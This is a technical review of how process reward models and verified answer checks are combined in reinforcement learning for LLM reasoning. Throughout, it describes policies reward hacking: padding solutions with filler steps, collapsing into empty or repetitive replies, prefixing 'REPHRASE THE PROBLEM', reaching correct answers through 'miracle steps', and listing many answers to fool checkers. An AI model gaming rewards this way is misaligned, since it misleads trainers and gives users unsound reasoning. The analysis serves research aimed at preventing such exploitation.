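Tying step rewards to the checked final answer only partly prevents exploitation. If step scores count only when the final answer is correct, a policy can't raise its reward by padding a wrong solution. Adding step scores to a verified outcome reward doesn't guarantee this. With either method, a policy can still pad correct solutions or reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Almost all the evidence comes from policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

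### Adding, gating and filtering

These methods use step scores differently, though papers often describe them all as combining process and outcome rewards. Addition adds the step scores to the verified outcome reward. Gating uses a check of the final answer to determine whether the step scores count. Filtering keeps the step scores out of the reward and uses them to choose which solutions the policy trains on.

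Suppose a correct answer to the baker's problem earns a reward of 1, and the policy writes three solutions. The first is correct and has four steps that score 0.90 each. The second is wrong and has four steps whose scores total 1.32, followed by 20 filler steps that score 0.20 each. The third is the first solution with the same 20 filler steps added.

| Solution | Sum of step scores | Reward with addition | Reward with gating | Reward with filtering |
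|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 3.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 1 |
| Padded, wrong | 5.32 | 5.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded, correct | 7.60 | 8.60 | 8.60 | 1 |

When step rewards are added to the final-answer reward, the padded wrong solution scores higher than the short correct one. Gating step rewards on a correct final answer reduces the wrong solution's reward to zero, but padding the correct solution still increases its reward. The average gated reward is 4.40, so the short correct solution has an advantage of 0.20 and the padded correct one has an advantage of 4.20.

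Filtering gives both correct solutions the same reward, and the outcome depends on which one the filter keeps. A filter based on the mean step score would keep the short solution, whose mean is 0.90, over the padded one, whose mean is 0.32. If the filler scored 0.97 instead, the padded solution's mean would be 0.96 and the filter would keep that one.

### When step scores outweigh the check

The collapse that Gao and colleagues saw with summed step scores happened even though every correct answer earned an extra reward of 5. When training averages the scores instead, a wrong solution can still earn more reward than a correct one. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues tested a mixed reward that gave the average step score a weight of 0.8 and correctness a weight of 0.2, so a wrong solution earns more whenever its average step score is more than 0.25 higher.

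This was the mixture that did worse than verified answers alone, and they note that *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the same. Both groups took the weight of 0.8 from an earlier paper that had recommended it, but a lower weight might have worked better for their policies.

### PURE with a few checked answers

The best-known success from adding a verified outcome reward to process rewards is PURE, which uses roughly the lowest step score as the process return. Cheng and colleagues gave the policy process rewards on all 8,000 training problems and added the outcome reward on a random 800. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for training on verified answers alone.

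About 4.5 of those 5 points come from AMC 2023, where the policy solved 33 of only 40 problems instead of 24. The policy answered each problem once, and the researchers reported results from the best version saved during training, which makes a lucky score on a small test more likely. *Logs of PURE* also gives results for 80 and 8,000 checked answers. The last column below leaves out AMC 2023.

| Training rewards | Average | AMC 2023 | Average of the other four |
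|---|---|---|---|
| Process rewards only | 49.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| Process rewards, 80 checked answers | 48.3% | 65.0% | 44.1% |
| Process rewards, 800 checked answers | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |
| Process rewards, 8,000 checked answers | 50.9% | 72.5% | 45.6% |
| 8,000 checked answers only | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |

(The published benchmark scores for process rewards alone actually average 48.3%, not 49.3%, so one of the published figures must be wrong.)

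Without AMC 2023, all five runs are within two points of each other, and there is no sign that 800 is an especially good number of checked answers. The results for the other two base models are a little more encouraging. Adding 800 checked answers beat using checked answers alone by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and little of either gain came from AMC 2023. However, half of the smaller model's gain came from solving two more AIME problems.

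The checked answers had a clearer effect on stability. With summed step scores, training collapsed when 800 problems had checked answers, but stayed stable and reached 51.2% when all 8,000 did. Adding a reward for the checked answer can therefore work even when step scores are summed, although it failed for Gao and colleagues with every answer checked. The difference may be due to the PRMs, since PURE's gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong, while the one Gao and colleagues used gave every filler step a positive score.

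A simple calculation suggests why checking only a tenth of the answers is weak protection. Let $c$ be the share of problems with a checked answer, $p$ the policy's chance of solving a problem, and $w$ the weight on the process reward. Let $u$ be the process reward for an empty reply and $m$ the process reward for a real attempt. If a correct answer earns 1, real attempts earn more on average only when

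$$c\,p>w\,(u-m)$$

Suppose the policy solves 70% of problems and the process reward weight $w$ is 1. If every answer is checked, real attempts earn more total reward on average than empty replies as long as their process reward is less than 0.70 lower. If only a tenth of answers are checked, the gap must be less than 0.07. PURE's runs at the normal weight still stayed stable, perhaps because real attempts scored well or because the policy never tried empty replies often enough to learn them. Doubling the weight halves the permitted gap, and the run with doubled process rewards did collapse, but into repetition rather than empty replies.

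### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, use a strict gate to train a model that writes code. The policy writes its reasoning and then a program, and the reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{tests}}+R_{\text{tests}}\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout, $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 only if the program passes every test, and $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is a learned score between 0 and 1. A well-formatted response gets a total reward of 1 if the program fails and between 2 and 3 if it passes, so reasoning that looks good can't raise a failing program's reward above a passing one's.

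The reward model gives one score to the whole reasoning section instead of scoring each step. It learned from pairs in which a language model had improved or deliberately damaged a piece of reasoning, for example by adding irrelevant steps. The method is better evidence about gating than about step scores, because the policy had no sum of step scores to inflate.

A policy based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 57.4% accuracy on coding benchmarks when trained with the reasoning score and 54.9% when trained without it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.5% on three mathematics benchmarks with the score and 48.0% without it. Two more correct answers on AIME account for 2.2 points of that 3.5-point difference, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.0% in both cases.

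On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, responses were 22 to 24% shorter with the gated reward than without any reasoning reward. Padding was therefore not a problem here, perhaps because the reward model had learned to give irrelevant steps lower scores.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the gate had to be strict by multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, so a program that passed nine of ten tests kept 90% of its reasoning reward. Over the first 500 training steps, this softer gate consistently gave lower accuracy than the strict one. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy exploiting unreliable scores for the reasoning behind wrong programs. That explanation is plausible, but lower accuracy alone doesn't prove it.

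A strict gate also gives the learned reasoning score more influence on problems the policy has mastered. When all eight programs for a problem pass, ordinary GRPO makes no reward-driven update because the rewards are equal. Adding the reasoning score usually makes the rewards differ, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation. If four responses have a reasoning score of 0.80 and four have 0.82, their advantages are −1 and +1. Four failing and four passing programs would get the same advantages from test results alone. Fan and colleagues consider this extra signal a benefit, but the learned score alone determines the update on these problems.

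### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), the policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and the PRM's scores count only if all eight are wrong, when the verified outcome reward can't tell them apart. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses only the verified outcome reward. If all are right, training makes no reward-driven update.

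The policy often fails all eight attempts at a problem. If it has a 5% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, it fails all eight 66% of the time. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and the 7-billion-parameter policy did so on 41.7%.

The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for the smaller policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The runs without a gate used only PRM scores, so they don't test adding those scores to a final-answer reward.

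| Reward | Without a gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of each step's score and all later ones | 21.7% | 27.8% (VeriGate) |

Training on verified answers alone averaged 24.8%. VeriGate averaged 3.0 points higher, and most of the benefit came from the gate, since even the product of step scores did well with the gate applied. But Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, averaged 26.6% without a PRM. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate raised the average from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. One more correct AIME answer accounts for about 8 points of the 12% figure.

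Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the verified outcome reward to the reward for every step. Changing the outcome reward's weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. This is an unusual way to add the outcome reward, though. If training then sums the step rewards, a correct solution earns more reward the more steps it has.

They checked for reward hacking by scoring solutions with a second PRM that had played no part in training.

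| Training method | Score from the training PRM | Score from Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first policy had learned to score highly on one particular PRM. Scores for VeriGate's policy agreed much better between the two PRMs, but that policy got no more answers right in this comparison.

Wrong solutions with high PRM scores tended to have more words and more steps, but Agrawal and colleagues compared lengths only for the policy trained on the product. Length matters for VeriGate too, because it sums the scores from each step onward. Consider a group of two wrong solutions, one with four steps and one with ten, in which every step scores 0.5. The sum for the first step is 2.0 in the short solution and 5.0 in the long one. VeriGate subtracts the average of the sums for all 14 steps, 2.32,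 and divides by their standard deviation, 1.42. The first step then gets an advantage of −0.23 in the short solution and +1.89 in the long one, although every step has the same score.

The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if all the summed rewards for a problem shift or scale together. A policy therefore can't gain from a habit that inflates every solution's reward equally, but it could still gain by writing more steps than the other solutions in the group. The smaller policy could write only 512 tokens per solution, which left little room for padding. The updates on problems with mixed results, which use no step scores, may also have limited padding.

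### Rewarding only the text before the first error

Liu and colleagues also use a PRM on wrong solutions, but only to find the first error. A correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. No part of a wrong solution can therefore get more than half the reward of a correct one, however many steps it contains.

They argue for rewarding these openings on the grounds that wrong solutions often start well. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions from training, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. When the policy continued from a correct opening, it solved at least once eight AIME 2025 problems that it had otherwise failed in all 32 attempts. Only one problem showed the reverse. However, the comparison favours the openings because the policy got 32 new attempts from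 each one.

The paper also analyses a simplified tree of possible solutions with $H$ steps and very few correct paths. With final-answer rewards, the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows at least about as fast as $2^H/H$, which is more than 50,000 for a 20-step solution. With rewards for correct openings, the number grows roughly in proportion to $H$.

The method depends on where the PRM places the error. Placing it too early leaves some correct text unrewarded, which does little harm, but placing it too late rewards a wrong step. On the wrong-answer solutions in ProcessBench, the PRM placed the error too early 25.0% of the time and too late 7.3% of the time. It found no error in another 4.5%, and the method gives such solutions no reward.

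To limit step inflation, Liu and colleagues give no reward for the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the question. If the question has 60 tokens and the opening has 200, only the first 140 tokens of the opening earn a reward. Leaving this stretch unrewarded greatly reduced step counts, and the runs that did so scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than training on verified answers alone. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the stretch by experiment and don't expect it to be best everywhere.

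### Using step scores to choose training examples

PROF, the method in *Beyond Correctness*, filters the solutions used for training. The policy generates more solutions than needed, and each one's score is the average of the PRM's scores for its steps. PROF then keeps as even a mix of correct and incorrect solutions as possible. It keeps the highest-scoring correct solutions. One version chooses the incorrect solutions at random, and another keeps the lowest-scoring ones. GRPO then trains the policy on the remaining solutions using only the verified outcome reward.

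Filtering limits the effect of a high PRM score. A step score can decide whether a solution enters the update, but it can't raise a correct solution's reward above 1 or make a wrong one count as correct. Among correct solutions, the filter still favours whatever style the PRM overrates, much like best-of-$n$ selection repeated in every round.

Ye and colleagues accounted for changes in step count with a formula that subtracts a penalty from the mean score if a solution has only one step or reaches a set maximum number of steps. Adding unnecessary steps carries no penalty if the total stays below that maximum.

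The PROF paper reports that Qwen and LLaMA models trained with PROF had better accuracy and reasoning quality than the baselines. The advantage was still almost 2% when all methods used the same compute and the same number of samples per problem. PROF also depended less on a strong PRM.

The filter is fairly weak. In 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Anthropic's model Claude judged that 26.3% of the solutions with correct final answers contained flawed reasoning. Dropping the lowest-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, but dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. About 18% of those that remained were still flawed.

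### What an answer check can't control

The methods leave different gaps.

| Method | Can padding a correct solution pay? | Flawed reasoning with a correct answer | When every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding summed scores | Yes | Earns the full answer reward and any step reward | Step scores alone decide |
| Posterior-GRPO | Only if it raises the reasoning score | Earns the full answer reward and any reasoning reward | No reward for reasoning |
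| VeriGate | No | Earns the full answer reward if another sample is wrong | Step scores alone decide |
| Rewarding correct openings | No | Earns the full answer reward | The PRM's error locations decide |
| PROF | Yes, if the filter then keeps it | Earns the full answer reward unless the filter drops it | No reward-driven update |

Flawed reasoning behind correct answers is common enough to matter. Ye and colleagues give the example of a problem about finding a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides should have different weights even if none were counterfeit, so the deductions that follow are unsupported. The final answer, two weighings, is still correct and earns the full reward.

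Passing tests is an even weaker sign that the reasoning behind a program is sound. Fan and colleagues had a language model judge the reasoning behind about 33,000 programs written by a 32-billion-parameter model. The judge found flawed reasoning behind 62% of the programs that passed their tests and 66% of those that failed. It agreed with human reviewers on 91 of 100 sampled cases. A gate based on these tests would therefore let through a lot of flawed reasoning, which the learned score alone would have to detect.

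A gate can also reward faulty reasoning if its check misses errors in the final answer. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a policy trained without the reasoning score wrote a program to recognise perfect squares that didn't handle negative numbers correctly. The program passed the basic tests and failed only on a more thorough set. With only the basic tests, the gate would have rewarded the reasoning that caused the mistake.

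None of these gates can operate on tasks with no checkable answer, such as judging an argument or giving advice. Using the policy's most common answer as a substitute is risky, since the *ScalePRM* policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. PURE comes closest to handling such tasks, because 7,200 of its 8,000 training problems had no checked answer. But those problems came from the same mathematics dataset as the 800 with checked answers, so the result doesn't show that checks on mathematics would stop a policy from exploiting step rewards on an essay.

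## Are dense learned step rewards easier to exploit than a checked final answer?

Dense learned step rewards are usually easier to exploit than a checked final answer, but only partly because they give more scores per solution. PRM rewards are both dense, meaning they score every step, and learned, meaning a model estimates them. Policies have also exploited learned rewards that score only whole solutions, and some dense rewards have worked well when their total was bounded. Most of the evidence comes from policies with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

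### Why step scores give a policy more to exploit

A final-answer check scores each solution once, regardless of the reasoning before the answer, while a PRM scores every step and so has more chances to be wrong. Suppose a PRM gives high scores to 2% of bad steps, independently of each other. The chance that a solution contains at least one overrated step is 2% if it has one bad step and 45% if it has 30. Training then makes whatever earned the high scores more common, so the error rate will probably rise above 2%.

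If training adds up the step scores, the reward from the PRM's scoring errors has no upper limit. The PRM also has to score text that drifts away from its training data, while the answer checker still compares two short expressions. A policy can rarely pass that check without the right answer.

### Separating density from learning

Comparing a PRM with a final-answer check changes density and learning at the same time. The table separates them.

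| | Final result only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | An ORM estimates whether the whole solution is correct | A PRM scores each step |
| Verified | A program compares the final answer with the known one | A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof |

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof, written in a formal language such as Lean, follows from the earlier ones. It rejects wrong steps, however fluent, but accepts useless ones. If a policy earned 1 for every accepted step, it could increase its reward by proving that 1 = 1 hundreds of times.

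A step reward can also be exploitable even if it isn't learned. Fan and colleagues trained household and shopping agents with step scores from a general-purpose model. When they used a hand-written rule instead, the agent earned reward for actions that did nothing for the task. A program applies such a rule exactly, but the rule may test for the wrong thing.

### What the direct comparisons found

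Gao and colleagues compared three of the four cells using the same policy. Adding an ORM's score to the verified outcome reward made almost no difference (30.57% accuracy against 30.58%), nor did adding bounded step scores through Delta. Only the unbounded sum of step scores did serious damage.

This doesn't show that an ORM is safe to train against. A correct answer was worth 5 in these runs. If the ORM's score had a weight of 1, as the step scores did, a wrong solution could earn at most 1 and a correct one at least 5, so the policy would have gained little reward by exploiting the ORM's mistakes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the ORM made no difference because the answer check already provided the same information more accurately.

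Without an answer check, a policy can also exploit a learned reward that scores only whole solutions. In *ScalePRM*, training against an outcome reward model (ORM) collapsed at about step 400, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton got their classic overoptimization curves from models that score whole responses.

The agent experiments by Fan and colleagues let us compare three methods along the verified row. Ordinary GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same reward, based on whether the attempt succeeded. GiGPO also compares attempts that pass through the same situation, such as standing in the same room with the same object, so each step gets its own credit, based entirely on verified outcomes. The third method adds a learned score to GRPO. A general-purpose model, which the researchers did not train for these tasks, estimates the probability that each step made progress.

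The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, averaged over training runs. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, and the policy was tested both in rooms it had seen in training and in rooms it hadn't.

| Training method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcomes only | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO, step credit from outcomes | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
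| GRPO with learned step scores | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO with learned step scores | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |

On ALFWorld, most of the improvement came from GiGPO, which gives dense credit without a learned reward. This makes sense because every attempt failed in 9 of the 16 groups in the first round of training, so GRPO could learn nothing from the outcomes in those groups. Learned scores added 4.9 points over GiGPO in ALFWorld's seen rooms and 3.5 points on WebShop.

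Dense learned rewards were useful in these runs, but the design meant that padding could earn little extra reward. Each score affected only its own step, so high scores on later steps did not benefit earlier ones. The scores were also measured relative to the average for comparable steps, and the scoring model was given the outcome of the attempt. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their step credit can still change which behaviour training favours.

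### Can a policy learn as much from final rewards?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from the total reward for each attempt is statistically no harder than learning from the true reward for each step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The result applies to a fixed collection of recorded attempts that covers the relevant steps well enough. It bears on whether to use step rewards, because their risks might be worth taking if a policy needed vastly more data to learn from final rewards.

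Their method looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. An ordinary learning algorithm can then use these fitted step rewards as if someone had supplied them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for a policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

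$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average total reward under the fitted step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. Keeping the same error with twice as many steps takes up to eight times as many attempts, if coverage stays the same. The number of attempts needed therefore grows substantially with the number of steps, but far more slowly than if it doubled with every added step.

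The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all steps, of how often the policy takes a step to how often that step appears in the recorded attempts. If a policy takes a step in 20% of its attempts and the step appears in 2% of the recorded ones, the ratio for that step is 10.

Recorded attempts can cover a new policy's individual steps much better than its full sequences. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps. The choices in the recorded attempts are random, while the new policy always takes the first option. Each of its choices appears in half of the recorded attempts, so $C(\pi)$ is 2, but its full sequence appears in only one attempt in 1,024.

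Totals can reveal information about the rewards of individual steps, even though errors within one attempt can cancel. For example, the fitted function could rate the first half of an attempt 0.5 too high and the second half 0.5 too low. But when many different beginnings lead to the same situation and many different endings follow it, the errors have to cancel in every combination, so the error must be nearly the same for all the beginnings, and for all the endings. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie base their main lemma on this observation, which is why the bound needs coverage only of individual steps.

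This argument helps much less with written solutions. A language model's state is all the text so far, so two solutions share a state only if they are identical up to that point. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note, in discussing a related training method, that step coverage then becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole sequences. In the ten-step example, $C(\pi)$ would rise from 2 to 1,024. Standard guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on the same coverage term, so the two kinds of reward remain comparable, but both guarantees become weak.

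### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares true totals with true step rewards, and it assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. A PRM trained on mistaken or biased labels satisfies neither condition, so the theorem doesn't cover optimization against such a PRM.

The coverage term suggests how overoptimization can happen. Suppose a worthless reply appears in one of every 10,000 recorded attempts, and the trained policy always writes that reply. Then $C(\pi)$ is at least 10,000, so the permitted error is at least 100 times larger than for a policy that behaves like the recorded data. If the reply never appears in the data, there is no guarantee.

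In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to algorithms that collect new attempts as they learn, which is closer to how developers train reasoning models. Learning from outcomes again needed only polynomially more attempts than learning from step rewards when one fixed mix of steps would cover everything the candidate policies might do.

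However, the same paper also constructs two-step problems where the number of attempts an algorithm needs grows roughly with $d^2$ under step rewards but exponentially with $d$ under outcome rewards, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the reward function. Whether outcome rewards are nearly as informative as step rewards therefore depends on the kind of problem.

Chen and colleagues also warn that an algorithm that fits a reward model first and then explores with it can get stuck in a region where it never collects the attempts that would correct the model. More attempts don't help, because they come from the same region. The researchers avoid this by choosing the reward model and the estimates of future reward together as new data arrives.

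### Rewarding progress instead of expected success

Anyone using step rewards has to decide what they should measure. Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance that a given policy will succeed if it continues after a step, which is called the policy's Q-function in reinforcement learning. The policy's advantage function measures how much the step changes that chance.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantage function of any fixed policy $\mu$ is a valid process reward. For every policy $\pi$,

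$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

where $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ is the average total that $\pi$ earns when the advantages of $\mu$ serve as step rewards. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best policy under these rewards is also the best policy under the true ones. The Q-function has no such guarantee.

In their counterexample, a policy first chooses to approach a problem with algebra or with a diagram, then works carefully or carelessly. Careful algebra always succeeds and careless algebra never does. With a diagram, careful work succeeds two-thirds of the time and careless work half the time. The fixed policy $\mu$ chooses algebra but is always careless, so its chance of success is 0 after choosing algebra and would be ½ after choosing a diagram.

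| Path | True success rate | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Algebra, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Diagram, careful | ⅔ | ½ + ⅔ = 1⅙ | ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ |
| Diagram, careless | ½ | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + 0 = ½ |

Summed Q-values rank the careful diagram highest, although careful algebra succeeds more often. They count the benefit of starting with the diagram twice, once when the policy chooses it and again as part of the final success rate. Summed advantages match the true success rates exactly because $\mu$ never succeeds here. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel, so a filler step that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns no reward.

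Every Q-value and advantage in the example is exact, so the misleading result comes entirely from the choice of reward. Learned advantages also have estimation error, and the corresponding guarantee weakens as the errors grow, the solutions get longer or the coverage gets worse.

### Process advantage verifiers

The best-known training result for this idea comes from Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*. Their process advantage verifier (PAV) is a PRM that estimates how much each step changes another policy's chance of success. They call this other policy the prover. Training weights each step by

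$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $s$ is the problem and the text so far, and $a$ is the next step. The first term is the training policy's own chance of reaching the correct answer after that step. The second is the prover's change in its chance of success, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. A useful step can therefore receive credit even when the policy later makes a mistake and gets the answer wrong.

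The prover has to differ from the policy being trained. If they were the same, the advantages would lead to the same update as the answer reward alone. The prover also can't be too weak or too strong, because one that nearly always fails, or one that can recover from any step, gives every step an advantage near zero.

One way to make a stronger prover is to give the original policy $K$ attempts and count a success if any is right. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose one next step gives the policy a 10% chance of success and another gives it 20%.

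| Attempts | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 34.4% | 59.0% | 24.6 points |
| 32 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 3.4 points |

The better step stands out with four attempts but barely does with 32. Four attempts also worked best in experiments where PAVs guided a search for solutions. Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that the policy's guaranteed improvement grows with how much the prover's advantages vary between possible steps, and shrinks if the prover's and the policy's assessments of which steps are good differ too much. A weaker prover can therefore help a stronger policy.

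Training with step rewards on MATH made two policies from Google's Gemma family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, more than 7 percentage points more accurate than training on answers alone. It also took about a fifth to a sixth as many training samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies.

Their paper calls this an improvement over ORM rewards, but the baseline run rewarded final answers that matched the known answer. In the two-by-two table's terms, the experiment added learned step rewards to verified final rewards. It didn't compare dense and final-only versions of a learned reward.

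The step rewards had a large influence. For the smaller policy, their weight $\alpha$ was 5, so raising the prover's estimated chance of success by 0.2 in one step counted as much as certainty of a correct answer. Accuracy still improved over 10,000 updates, although a limit of 512 tokens per solution left little room for padding.

The sample-efficiency figure excludes the computation used to build the PAV. Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 partial solutions for each base policy and labeled each one using about 20 continuations, or roughly six million per policy. The smaller policy's whole training run used 320,000 solutions, if its batch size of 32 counts individual solutions. A PAV may still be worth building if researchers can reuse it across many runs.

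One of their failed runs helps show whether density itself is to blame. When they used the prover's Q-values instead of its advantages, the policy learned to begin every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The line received a positive reward because the prover could still solve the problem after it. Advantages gave the line almost no reward, since rephrasing barely changed the prover's chance of success. Both versions scored every step with a learned model, but only the Q-values led to this behaviour. The policy still attempted the problems, and one of the four printed solutions reaches the right answer.

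Setlur and colleagues explain the failure differently from the two-path example, which gives a second reason to prefer advantages over Q-values, even when training doesn't add up the scores. In their training formula, each prover score counts only for its own step, so Q-values and advantages would give the same update if the policy could try every possible next step. Real training samples only a few, so a trivial step with a positive score can become more likely before the policy has tried a better one.

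Later studies, using different methods, support dense rewards to varying degrees. Fan and colleagues' agents outperformed GRPO by 13 to 29 percentage points. PRIME did much better than training on answers alone in its developers' tests, but only slightly better in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the task and on how much the baseline already learns from outcomes.

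### How a policy can exploit an answer check

A final-answer check can also reward unsound reasoning when it leads to the right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy trained only on answer checks. Four annotators helped sort the faults in the reasoning into six kinds.

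| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing a rule on three numbers and declaring it true for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
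| Harmless error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

The baker's subtraction error belongs in the last group. Some of the other faults matter more because they let the policy skip the hard part of a problem. In one example, the policy has to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it writes down the correct pair, tests it with a single number and gives it as the only solution.

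Miracle steps may come partly from memory. Mang and colleagues asked the model for a final answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable responses. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of those with other faults. This fits the idea that the model had seen the answers before, but some answers may also be easier to guess.

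Larger models made the same kinds of mistake. The researchers chose 32 questions on which every correct answer from the small policy had used faulty reasoning, then gave them to leading models of 2025. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are probably much higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the questions were selected for this fault. Newer models may also do better.

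Answer checkers can make mistakes too. A simple text match may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, and a loose one may accept a response that merely contains the right number. Even rare false acceptances matter on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a policy solves half the problems, about 1% of its rewarded solutions are wrong, but if it solves only 5%, that share rises to about 16%. A policy that learns to trigger false acceptances, for instance by listing many possible answers, can raise the share much further.

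A policy that exploits a PRM may stop solving problems altogether. A policy that passes an answer check through unsound reasoning stays accurate on similar problems, but its explanations are unreliable and its shortcuts may fail elsewhere. An answer check is therefore much harder to exploit if the aim is correct answers, but it has a serious gap as a check on reasoning.

### A learned reward that beat the answer check

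Mang and colleagues tried to close this gap with a learned reward for whole solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, listing what a sound solution had to establish. A 4-billion-parameter reward model then used the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10, and this score replaced the answer check in training.

After training, the researchers had each policy attempt every AIME 2024 problem 1,024 times. The policy trained with rubrics produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the one trained on answers. Across their tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the policy wrote out more of its reasoning.

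Both rewards in this comparison belong in the final-only column of the two-by-two table, and the learned one performed better. The rubric gave the reward model information about each problem that an ordinary ORM doesn't have, which may explain much of the improvement. Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples and judged the final solutions, though human checks found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained policy.

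The run lasted only 200 training steps, so it is weak evidence about whether the policy would eventually exploit the rubric scores. PURE's policy was still improving at step 200 of its own run. The rubric-trained policy's responses also grew longer. Mang and colleagues argue that this wasn't reward hacking, because longer responses were less likely to be correct. But a policy can gain from length if longer responses get higher rubric scores, whether or not they are correct, so the test should compare response length with rubric score.

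### An experiment that would separate the two causes

A clean test would train four copies of the same policy on the same problems, varying only whether rewards come at every step or only at the end, and whether a learned model produces them. The step rewards should measure how much each step changes a prover's chance of success, as process advantage verifiers (PAVs) do.

| | Final result only | Every step |
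|---|---|---|
| Verified | Whether the final answer matches the known one | The change in the prover's success rate, measured by sampling continuations and checking their answers |
| Learned | An ORM's estimate of whether the answer matches | A PAV's estimate of the same change |

The prover's changes in success rate add up to its final success minus its chance of success at the start, which the policy can't affect, so none of the four rewards would be unbounded. The ORM and PAV should be the same size and learn from the same solutions. Runs with learned rewards shouldn't include an answer check, because it could hide exploitation, but researchers would still record true accuracy and read samples of the reasoning.

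If both learned runs collapsed and both verified runs stayed stable, the main cause would be the use of learned rewards. If the PAV run collapsed much sooner than the ORM run, that would mean dense rewards make a flawed reward model easier to exploit. A decline in the verified step run would point to a problem with dense rewards themselves or to noise in the measured success rates. Each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds.

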